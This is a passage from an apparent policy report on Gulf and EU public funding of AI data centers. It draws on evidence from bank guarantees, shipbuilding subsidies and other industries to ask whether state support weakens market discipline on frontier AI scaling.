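Not every Gulf investor would accept Amodei's terms. Humain plans a $10 billion fund for AI companies around the world, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says it will back only those that commit to doing some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employing people in the country. "We don't do passive investments," he said (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). A developer that private investors had abandoned would find it hard to refuse such conditions.

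### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 leads the project and is building the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. That phase should cost about $30 billion, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said it would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models.

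| Part of the project | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 megawatts | Construction finished, commissioning under way |
| Stargate UAE as a whole | 1 gigawatt | Preparations for the next phase under way |
| Full campus | 5 gigawatts | Layout under review |

Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the completion of the two buildings on December 8. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* added that commissioning, the testing before a data center opens, was starting. The finished part has a capacity of 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus. At two kilowatts per chip, that would run about 100,000 of Nvidia's B300s, which is a substantial cluster but only a fortieth of what OpenAI plans in Ohio.

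A Gulf state, however wealthy, still needs the US government's permission to buy American AI chips. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That investment makes the UAE a funder of American computing as well as a host.

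In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allotment would fill roughly a third of the first 200 megawatts of the campus. The first Nvidia chips arrived there in May 2026.

In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the UAE "enhanced favorable treatment" in a rule that moved the country into a more trusted export category. Access to advanced chips still depends on approval of each company, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Those that no longer need a license include the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026).

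The approval of G42 and Core42 lapses on April 6, 2027 unless the bureau acts, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. That is well before most of the campus could open. G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates thinks an American majority would help G42 keep its access to chips. Saudi Arabia doesn't have the UAE's export control status, and Soliman sees Humain's search for foreign investors as preparation for a similar arrangement.

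The American government also has reasons to keep the Emirates happy. The July rule credited the UAE with a "key role" in the war against Iran and promised favorable review of chip applications involving MGX. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) recounts that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. If such ties make Washington reluctant to withhold chips, American export policy will constrain the Gulf's AI plans less than the text of the rule suggests.

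### What the war changed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

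The Emirati authorities then began to revise the plan. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, based on six people familiar with the matter, that the first phase would go ahead with added protection and that the rest would probably be spread over several sites. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and halls inside mountains for military data. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, which is true of the first 200 megawatts. Nobody has published a cost or schedule for the redesign, but building a data center inside a mountain would probably be expensive and slow.

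The war also slowed tourism, held back oil and gas exports through Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and left governments paying for repairs and weapons. Higher oil prices made up for part of this. Saudi Arabia produced an average of 7.9 million barrels a day in the first nine months of 2026, down from 9.3 million a year earlier, but sold its oil for an average of $88.70 a barrel, and total government revenue was 3.7% above budget.

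Saudi spending rose much more. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) puts the 2026 deficit at 245 billion riyals ($65 billion), or 4.9% of economic output, against a planned 165 billion. The 2027 budget cuts total spending by 3.1% but raises military spending by 3%. The economy shrank by 3.8% in the year to the third quarter, according to Ya Libnan's *Saudi Arabia shifts Vision 2030 spending amid economic and security pressure* (2026). The economy minister, Faisal Alibrahim, said the country had moved from delivery "at any cost" to delivery "at the right cost".

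PIF has told the companies it owns to draw less on state money. Humain, one of those companies, is preparing to list its shares by 2029 and trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund from investors at home and abroad. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal called the listing "a funding-discipline decision as much as a monetization one". He added that it would come in the middle of construction, with most of the spending still ahead.

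So far, much of the new money has come from other parts of the Saudi state. The state owns nearly all of Aramco, and Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) describes Aramco's payment of about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), published a week later, reports loans from the national infrastructure fund. This resembles the pattern Kornai described, since one state body limits its support and two others step in.

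Even so, these sums would cover only a small part of Humain's plan to build 3 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, about six times Saudi Arabia's entire capacity in early 2026. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $90 billion. Aramco's cash, the infrastructure fund's loans and the planned $2.5 billion fund add up to $5.8 billion, about 6% of the cost. Humain will need most of the rest from lenders and customers, who can refuse.

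The Emirati funds have held up much better. In the first three months of the war, the five biggest Gulf investors spent almost $26 billion, a faster rate than over the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) reported $53.9 billion for the first half of the year, with Abu Dhabi's funds making about half of the deals. The Emirati investment minister told AFP (2026) in May that the country's funds would continue to invest at home and abroad. He had an incentive to reassure foreign partners, but the figures support his claim.

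### Patient money or a price limit

The case for treating Gulf money as a soft budget is that ruling families control it. They don't need a vote in parliament to cover a loss, and they can count influence in Washington or a data center at home as part of the return. Funds that kept buying while missiles were landing nearby also seem unlikely to be scared off easily. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it might save a weak developer to protect the value of its stakes in the others.

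The funds' record with SoftBank gives a developer less reason to hope for a rescue. PIF and Mubadala supplied about $60 billion of SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which had $93 billion in 2017 to invest in technology companies and put billions into the office-rental company WeWork. The two Gulf funds tolerated years of losses, but when SoftBank later wanted to invest another $16 billion in WeWork, they objected, according to press reports at the time, and SoftBank cut the sum to $2 billion. After WeWork's attempt to go public collapsed in 2019, SoftBank, a private-sector company, rescued it with its own money.

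In April 2026, PIF's governor announced that the fund would cut the international share of its investments from 30% to 20%. For a $925 billion fund, that would mean about $90 billion less invested abroad. Patterson considers this a long-term change in strategy more than a reaction to the war. She doubts that Gulf capital will disappear, but warns that no other source of similar size is available to replace it, so American technology companies might have to borrow more.

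In December the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf’s Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe* found that Gulf money was still funding American AI, but "on tighter terms". This fits Saudi Arabia better than the UAE, because Riyadh has increasingly behaved as if its budget were limited, while Abu Dhabi has behaved like a patient investor.

Neither has yet had to make the decision that matters for a safety brake, which is whether to fund a leading American developer that private investors have abandoned, because none has been abandoned. The war was a poor test of what they would do, because it strained Gulf budgets while also helping to make private money more expensive. If AI stocks collapsed but oil exports were unaffected, the funds' existing shares would lose value but their income would not fall. Abu Dhabi might then want to buy cheap stakes in OpenAI just when other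 investors wanted to sell.

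## The European Union: shared funding for AI gigafactories

The European Union, like the Gulf states, wants AI data centers on its own soil, but it offers to fund only part of them and leaves the rest to private partners. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), announced InvestAI, a €200 billion investment plan. According to Hess and Sieker's *Built for Purpose?* (2025), it included a €20 billion fund for *AI gigafactories*, very large data centers for training and running the most capable models. By December 2026 the EU had firmly committed about €1 billion to these sites and had not yet chosen who would build them.

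### From AI factories to gigafactories

The gigafactories are meant to be bigger versions of the EU's existing "AI factories", which researchers, start-ups and small firms use to develop and test AI. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a Luxembourg-based body through which the EU and 38 countries pay for supercomputers, supports 19 AI factories in 16 countries. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) puts the investment in them at €2.6 billion. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, can do the work of about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the law that made gigafactories possible, describes the AI factories as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models".

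EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite bids for seven gigafactories of two sizes, which would open in two phases.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size, after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
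| Further EU money per site, if the next budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The tender counts chips in H100 equivalents, so a bidder with newer chips needs far fewer than the 100,000 cutting-edge chips per site that press reports often describe.

The whole program should cost about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). EU money can cover up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match it. The private partners pay for everything else, including the buildings and the running costs. Only the first phase has firm public money, about €2 billion, or a fifteenth of the program's total cost. The other €4 billion from the EU depends on a 2028–2034 budget that its members are still negotiating.

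Eighteen member states have joined the scheme. A consortium must name a lead partner under EU control, and EuroHPC told bidders in June to expect minimum requirements for turnover and for experience in running AI data centers. Independent experts and a financial institution then help EuroHPC's board rank the bids by technical quality, benefit to European AI, financial viability, size and price.

EuroHPC opened bidding on July 30, 2026, and closed it on December 3 for the large sites. It extended the deadline for the medium sites to February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The Commission wants the infrastructure running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

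### What a gigafactory could train

After expansion, the seven sites would together have at least 930 megawatts of capacity, slightly more than the first tenth of OpenAI's Ohio campus, which is due by 2028. The two buildings G42 just finished in Abu Dhabi already have more capacity than the EU requires of any single site.

The comparison with a training run is even less favorable. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hess and Sieker report that the compute needed for leading models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. On that trend, a leading model needed about 85 times as much by March 2026, or 8.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might use a third of that capacity. A site with 100,000 H100 equivalents would then perform about 10²⁷ operations a year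 and need about ten months to train the model.

No site will reach that size before 2028, and leading training runs will be larger by then. Even if growth in training compute slows to 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, a leading run in March 2028 would need about 5.3 × 10²⁷ operations and would occupy the site for five years. Finishing it in three months would take 20 such sites, and all seven gigafactories together are equivalent to six.

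The French company Mistral is the only European developer that Hess and Sieker count as a leading AI laboratory. By October 2025, 36 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, two of them by Mistral and 28 by American developers. If Mistral had a large gigafactory to itself for three months, it could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which the trend implies was normal for a leading model in mid-2025. Better algorithms would make the result stronger than a 2025 model, and DeepSeek has shown how much a developer can do with limited compute. But Mistral would still be several years behind the frontier in computing power. In the simplest models of an AI race, a competitor that far behind has no effect on how careful the leader is.

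Mistral would also have to share the site. Public buyers receive compute in proportion to what they pay, so the EU's maximum share of a large site is equivalent to using the whole site for two months a year. The EU may give some of that time for free to developers of open frontier models, chosen through a competition. Operators need only make their best efforts to give very large training jobs a single block of chips.

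### State aid and the private partners' risk

EU law bars national governments from favoring selected companies with public money in ways that distort competition and trade between member states, unless the Commission approves. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.2 billion of State aid* describes an approval that let seven governments support cloud computing projects, which were expected to attract another €1.4 billion of private investment. For rescues, the Commission's 2014 guidelines normally required a large company to bear at least half the cost of its restructuring and ruled out a second rescue for ten years. These limits are close to a legal ban on soft budgets, but the Commission relaxed its State aid rules during the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, so lenders might expect the same if the whole AI industry were in trouble.

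The gigafactory tender appears designed to keep the matching national money from counting as state aid. A payment counts only if the state itself decided to make it, a condition lawyers call *imputability*. Partly for this reason, governments will have no role in judging the bids, according to a EuroHPC JU guide written for them. Even a government that agreed to fund only sites wholly within its borders would raise doubts about imputability. Any national money beyond the matching amount must follow state aid rules. France therefore cannot steer its contribution to a consortium of its choice, whereas Beijing could buy shares in DeepSeek and Washington in Intel.

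The public money also comes only after a site opens. The EU and the governments promise to buy compute at an agreed price for the first five years, but they will not pay for construction. Suppose a consortium spends €5 billion, including €4 billion on computing equipment. If governments only match the EU's money, the public purchases can be worth at most 34% of the equipment cost, or €1.36 billion.

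- If the site never opens, the public pays nothing, and the partners lose whatever they have spent.
- If it opens but other customers bring in only €1 billion after running costs, the partners lose €2.64 billion.

The partners bear the full loss from every further euro of missing revenue. Under a guarantee covering 60% of losses, like the one in the earlier training-run example, taxpayers would bear 60 cents of each euro.

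The promise still moves some risk to the public. BTW Media argues that a one-third contribution combined with a guaranteed customer can reassure investors more than a grant of the same size, and may attract infrastructure funds that would not bet on forecasts of AI demand. This kind of support pays for projects private investors would have refused. A fixed price also protects the operator if the market price of compute falls, and taxpayers lose money if nobody uses the time they have bought.

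The expansion money resembles the second round of funding in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, where a lender finds it hard to abandon a half-finished project. The EU's threat to stop funding is more believable than a state bank's, because the expansion depends on the consortium meeting its contractual obligations and on a new EU budget, which all member governments must approve. A disappointing first phase would give any of them a reason to refuse.

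Private lenders can refuse funding earlier than that. Nokia, the telecom company Telia, the neoclouds Verda and Nscale, and the energy storage company Skeleton are bidding together for a gigafactory, as Stan reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). There were already doubts about Nscale's financing in connection with its deal with Anthropic. If credit for neoclouds stays scarce, some gigafactory projects may win public contracts and still not be built.

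This caution takes time. When national ministers agreed their position on the new law in late 2025, Polish minister Andrzej Szeptycki expected the call in January and told reporters that "Clarifications on State aid are necessary", according to Damiani. By spring, the Commission had delayed the call twice, according to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. It opened in July. State aid law was only one cause of the delay, as the EU also had to pass a new regulation and wait for 18 national budgets. If the first sites open in mid-2028, more than three years will have passed since von der Leyen's announcement, compared with less than a year to build a similar data center in China.

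### Who would use the chips

Private data centers of this size usually rely on an *anchor customer*, often a frontier developer that rents most of the space. Hess and Sieker think this model is unlikely to work in Europe, where Mistral is the only such developer. They recommend serving many smaller customers instead, with technical support that neoclouds do not offer, and requiring bidders to show who would use the chips. According to Science|Business, the Brussels think tank CEPS raised similar doubts in a report, asking whether the sites would become "Cathedrals in the Desert". CEPS (2025) also argued that electricity costs should confine gigafactories to countries with cheap, clean power.

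An informal survey in 2025 drew 76 proposals for 60 sites, but they came from companies that wanted to build the sites, so they are weak evidence of demand from users. The tender does call for letters of intent and contracts from future customers, and it allows American hyperscalers to be anchor customers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the companies with enough demand to fill the sites probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. In that case, European public money would help finance compute for American frontier developers. The effect would be small, because hyperscalers already lease much of Europe's new data center capacity without this help.

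Defenders of public compute reply that its purpose is to serve science, small firms and public services. The rules support this claim by letting public bodies, many EU-funded research projects and small firms doing their own innovation use the EU's share free of charge. In the first phase, EuroHPC plans to use 40% to 50% of the computing time it buys for ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and small firms, and the rest for tools for developing models. Supporters also want independence from American cloud companies, although the chips would still come from the United States.

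But this reply makes the size of the sites harder to justify. Thousands of small jobs do not need 100,000 closely connected chips, and the EU could serve many of them by enlarging its AI factories. A single huge site is most useful for training a very large model. The gigafactories will waste money without speeding up frontier scaling if the critics are right about demand. Strong demand would probably come from a large developer renting the chips, which could speed up scaling.

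### Paying for models that the EU regulates

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which it presumes could pose risks to society as a whole. By the same calculation as before, a large gigafactory could perform that many operations in about nine days in its first phase and in less than four after expansion. The EU is therefore helping to pay for machines whose most distinctive use is training the models it considers riskiest.

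The Commission can argue that it is better to have such models built in Europe. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, technologies developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety, security and ethics. But the AI Act already covers models sold in the EU, wherever developers train them, so a European site adds little legal control.

The combination could also create a conflict of interest. The Commission enforces the duties on the largest models and will have representatives on the public body that oversees each gigafactory. If one developer rented most of a site, strict enforcement against that developer could cost the site its main source of income. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports that the Commission presented more compute and simpler AI rules as parts of the same plan, but that does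 not show that the spending has weakened the rules. The Commission does not yet have much to lose by enforcing them, because any one site has at most €200 million of firm EU money.

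## What guarantees and subsidies did in other industries

Public support for AI is too recent to show how a developer behaves after years of relying on it, or after losing it. Banks, shipyards and aircraft makers have experienced both. When a government starts or stops helping some firms and leaves similar ones alone, economists can estimate the effect of the help by comparing how the two groups change.

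### Guarantees and risky loans

Until 2001, German public bodies guaranteed all the debts of the country's local savings banks. Private banks objected, and in July of that year Germany had to give up the guarantees because they broke European subsidy rules. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) studied the effect using the accounts of 452 savings banks and 87,702 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006.

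Without the guarantees, the banks lent more cautiously. The average borrower's financial health score, which combines five accounting ratios, improved by 7.7%, although Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003 would normally have made borrowers weaker. The average loan shrank by 17.5%, or about €102,000, and the banks' interest margins rose by 0.88 percentage points even though the remaining customers were safer.

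Gropp and colleagues also compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. They measured how far a bank's earnings would have to fall to wipe out its capital, relative to the usual swings in those earnings. Before 2001, the typical savings bank's safety margin was about a third of its competitors', and afterward it was about the same. But more than half of the convergence came from the competitors' margin shrinking by almost half. If the recession hurt the competitors more than the savings banks, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the guarantee.

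It is also unclear whether worried lenders caused the change. Around the time of the decision, the interest premium on savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while other banks' premium barely moved. The increase equals €60,000 a year on €100 million of debt. Investors already held these bonds, and the decision left the guarantee on existing debt in place. The savings banks also came to rely more on insured deposits, whose holders have little reason to watch a bank closely.

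The same decision seems to have had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, larger state-owned regional banks that lend to big companies. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,578 large corporate loans made between 1997 and 2008. After July 2001, Landesbanken lent to riskier companies than other banks and charged 0.27 to 0.66 percentage points less for comparable loans. They could still issue guaranteed bonds until July 2005, so they borrowed heavily while it was cheap and then had to find uses for the money. They also expected lower profits once the guarantee ended, which left them with less to lose if they failed. The Landesbanken that faced the biggest rating downgrades took the most extra risk. The sample contains only eight Landesbanken, so reckless management at a few of them could account for part of the result.

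Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, conclude that savings banks also took more risk, because the Landesbanken passed on some of their higher borrowing costs. This contradicts what Gropp and colleagues found for the same banks, so the direction of the effect remains unsettled even in this unusually clean experiment.

The four-year transition probably explains much of what the Landesbanken did. Likewise, if a government announces years ahead that it will stop guaranteeing data center loans, developers have a reason to borrow as much as possible before the deadline. The end-of-2026 deadline on the American tax credit for chip factories creates a similar incentive.

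A guarantee may also change the behavior of firms that don't have one. *The impact of state guarantees on banks' risk-taking* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2006) found that protected banks did not take higher risks but their competitors did. A protected bank can borrow cheaply and undercut its rivals, and their smaller profits give them less reason to be careful. If AI worked the same way, a federal guarantee for OpenAI would lead Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, to take more risks. The German evidence fits this poorly, because the savings banks' competitors became riskier after the guarantees ended, when they should have become safer.

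The clearest evidence that a rescue encourages risk comes from the United States. From October 2008, the Treasury bought $204.9 billion of shares in 707 banks and other financial firms to stabilize the system. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) used company filings to identify which of 521 listed firms had applied for the money, and found that the Treasury had approved 329 of the 416 applicants. They then compared approved applicants with rejected ones of similar size and financial health.

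Approved banks did not lend noticeably more, but they made riskier loans. The figures that follow are all relative to rejected banks. Approved banks became 4.9 percentage points more likely to grant mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income. The average interest yield on their loans rose by 23.1%, which suggests weaker borrowers, and they moved some of their investments from Treasury bonds into riskier securities. The government's money raised their capital ratios by 13.6%, so they looked safer by the measure that regulators watched most closely, but their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4%.

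Fifty-one of the approved banks never took the money, and their risk rose by a similar amount. The banks that took it and later repaid it did not become noticeably more careful. Both findings support Kornai's view that expecting help matters more than receiving it. A bank approved once could reasonably expect the government to protect it again.

The main weakness is that the Treasury didn't choose banks at random. It rejected weak applicants, and a weak bank denied a rescue may have to cut its risks, so part of the gap could come from rejected banks becoming more cautious. Duchin and Sosyura tried to correct for this by using banks' local ties to members of the House finance committees, which affected approvals but should not have affected risk directly. The results held, but they cover only a short period around one crisis. Esade's *Risky business* reports on research covering 1980 to 2014,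 which also concluded that bailouts encouraged the rescued banks to take risks.

This is evidence that AI developers who expect a rescue would take less care, but not that they would also build more, since the volume of lending hardly changed.

### Subsidies and volume

Subsidies had a large effect on how many ships China built. China built less than 10% of the world's ships around 2000. The government began treating shipbuilding as a strategic industry in 2006, and within a few years China was the largest producer. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) uses data on individual shipyards from 1998 to 2014 to model how yards decide to open, invest, produce and close, then runs the model without the subsidies to estimate their effect.

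With China's shipbuilding subsidies, 143 yards opened between 2006 and 2013, compared with 64 in a simulation without them. Investment was 80 billion yuan instead of 33 billion. China's share of the world market rose by more than 40%, but only 30% of its extra production added to the world's output of ships. The other 70% replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built.

Much of the new capacity stood idle when demand fell after the financial crisis. In that slump, Chinese shipyards would have produced 19% more relative to their capital if the government had never subsidized them. The number of active yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020.

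The next table shows the estimated cost of each kind of subsidy and its return, which is the extra lifetime profit of Chinese shipyards as a share of the money spent. A return below 100% means the subsidy cost the public more than the industry gained.

| Subsidy | Estimated cost, 2006–2013 | Return if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Help to open a yard, such as cheap land | 431 billion yuan | 32% |
| Help with production, such as cheap steel and export credit | 156 billion yuan | 50% |
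| Help with investment, such as low-interest loans | 37 billion yuan | 74% |
| All three together | 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) | 18% |

Combining the subsidies did worse than any single subsidy because cheap land attracted small, inefficient shipyards, and the other subsidies then kept them in business. The subsidies totaled almost half of the industry's revenue.

China did not publish these subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues inferred the amounts from how much Chinese yards' costs fell once the policy began. Any other cause of falling costs would therefore make the subsidies look too large. As a rough check, the estimated subsidy from cheap land is consistent with the policy leading about 80 extra yards to open, each worth a few billion yuan.

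The resemblance to AI is close in some ways. Local officials who offered cheap land got half-empty shipyards, much as their successors got half-empty data centers. Subsidized AI developers would also take business from others in the short run, because a chip used by one developer is unavailable to another. Total training might then grow much less than subsidized training.

In simulations with the same budget, production and investment subsidies returned 38% if the government paid them during the boom of 2006 to 2008 and 70% if it paid them during the slump that followed. China actually paid 90% of its subsidies during the boom. In a boom, firms already work near capacity and expansion is expensive. In a slump, subsidies put idle equipment back to work, and the weakest firms have already left the market.

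If the same holds for AI, government support during the boom of 2025 and 2026 had less effect than its size suggests, because private money was plentiful and chips and power were scarce. Support after a crash would have a much larger effect. Market discipline would also be slowing frontier scaling at that point, so a rescue in a slump would weaken this safety brake the most.

Barwick and colleagues also found better ways to spend the money. From 2013 the government directed its support to a "White List" of approved yards. Subsidizing only the 56 most profitable yards would have returned 71%, compared with 37% for subsidizing every yard. Only 31 of those 56 were on the official list, which favored state-owned companies. Subsidies with a fixed end date returned 55%, compared with 47% for permanent ones, and 75% if they also went only to productive yards. The best length was three to five years.

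The benefits also extended beyond shipyards' profits. The larger fleet lowered freight rates by an estimated 6% and increased China's trade by $144 billion a year. Welfare did not necessarily rise by the same amount, but the extra trade helps explain why a government might accept an 18% return. In *Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2024), the same economists found that shipbuilding programs in several countries had mixed success.

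State support has worked better in other industries. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) reviews recent research and finds it more favorable to industrial policy than earlier studies were. Much of the earlier work only measured correlations, and governments often help industries that are already in trouble, so a subsidy can look like the cause of a decline it was meant to prevent. In separate studies, Juhász found that French regions shielded from British competition by Napoleon's wars mechanized their cotton spinning faster and kept their lead after peace returned, and Lane found lasting growth in the heavy industries that South Korea promoted in the 1970s, even after the government ended its campaign in 1979.

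Such subsidies can correct the underinvestment that arises when rivals copy a firm's methods for free, a problem that AI research shares. But the safety-brake argument is about how fast capabilities grow. Under that argument, a good subsidy is more worrying than a wasteful one because it gives productive developers more compute.

State investment in AI itself falls somewhere between these cases. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced the holdings of 1,863 Chinese government venture funds through up to four layers of intermediate funds. Between 2000 and 2023, the funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms, an average of about $19 million per firm.

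Government funds chose firms that looked weaker than those private funds chose, which had produced three times as much software before investment. By the end of 2023, government-backed firms had increased their software output by about 500%. This was faster growth than privately backed firms achieved, though those firms still produced more in total. The government invested first in about 71% of the firms that received both kinds of money. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when its money had arrived through another fund.

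Being chosen therefore seems to have mattered more than the cash, as with the American banks that were approved for the money but never took it. Private investors may take a government fund's decision as a sign that a company suits official policy or will win official contracts. State money would then weaken market discipline by more than its amount suggests, because it would also make private investors less cautious.

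These results are weaker evidence of success than they appear. Growth is easier from a small base, and a count of software products does not measure their quality. The funds also chose the firms, so some might have grown anyway. Beraja and colleagues identified AI firms by keywords in their registration records, including "big data" and "automation", so the sample includes many companies that train no large models. They caution that nobody has yet shown whether the gains justify the money. At $19 million per firm, the funds were helping ordinary start-ups, and their results provide little evidence about support for a frontier developer.

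### How support ended

A government can support an expensive technology for a long time before having to decide whether it was worth the cost. In 1971 the aircraft maker Lockheed was close to bankruptcy. It had lost heavily on military contracts, and the British company that made the engines for its new airliner, the TriStar, had just collapsed. Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of Lockheed's bank loans, in a measure that passed the Senate by one vote.

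Lockheed recovered and gave up the guarantee in 1977, after ordinary lenders regained confidence in it. The government never had to pay the lenders. But the TriStar kept losing money, and Lockheed stopped making it in the 1980s after building 250, far fewer than it needed to break even. The guarantee was meant to protect Lockheed's military work and jobs, but it also kept a commercial failure going for another decade. Similarly, if the government rescued an AI developer to protect its defense contracts, it might also keep the developer's training program going.

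Support for the supersonic airliner Concorde lasted longer because two governments were paying. Britain and France agreed to build it in a 1962 treaty that had no withdrawal clause. Two years later, a new British government wanted to cancel the project but feared that France would take it to an international court. Costs rose from about £150 million to more than £1 billion. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options in 1973, which left the two countries' state airlines as the only real customers. Production ended in 1979 with 14 aircraft for airline service. The British government stopped paying for Concorde's upkeep in 1984, when British Airways took over the cost, and the last commercial flights were in 2003.

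Concorde's lack of customers kept its fleet tiny, but the British and French governments still finished developing it. AI development includes training more capable models, so a brake that acts only on later sales would come too late to prevent that training.

The United States was also developing a supersonic airliner, but Congress ended the project in March 1971, five months before the Lockheed vote. Voters had complained about the cost, the noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. Boeing, which was developing the plane with mostly public money, gave it up. A government that pays for most of a technology can therefore stop it quickly if it acts alone and the public turns against it. Shared projects are harder to cancel, which matters for AI campuses that depend on money from Japan or the Gulf.

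### From loan losses to accidents

For banks and shipyards, "risk" means bad loans or wasted money. The dangers of advanced AI are more like those of an industrial accident, which financial risk predicts poorly.

Nuclear power is a more direct comparison. For decades American utilities owned all the country's reactors, and regulators set electricity prices that covered the utilities' costs. The utilities were mostly private, but their budgets were soft in that customers paid for much of their inefficiency. Beginning in the late 1990s, utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that these companies would neglect safety to save money.

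*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation. Safety at the sold reactors did not get worse and may have improved. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned changes in power, which are a sign of malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. They also generated more electricity.

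Hausman thinks the reason is that a reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever the reactor shuts down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $30 per megawatt-hour loses $720,000 of revenue for every day it is closed. A utility that could recover its costs from its customers had less reason to prevent shutdowns.

The improvement is uncertain. Serious incidents are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems in the data and methods and finds a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, one that is not statistically significant in data from before 2008. Still, exposure to the market did not make reactors noticeably less safe. No study of this kind can measure the risk of a meltdown, the accident that matters most.

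Hausman adds that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without that regulator, owners have too little interest in safety, because their liability for a catastrophe is limited. AI developers face no inspection regime as strict. She also warns that the owner of a plant close to permanent closure might skip repairs, because few future profits remain to protect. A frontier developer that investors are about to abandon is in a similar position, so market discipline would give it the least reason to be careful when that discipline was strongest.

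The economist Nancy Rose studied large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially if they were among the smaller carriers in the study. This suggests that financial support for struggling airlines could prevent accidents. But airlines fly much the same aircraft whether or not they are short of money, whereas a frontier AI developer with more money builds a more powerful model. Public money could therefore make each model safer and still increase the total danger.

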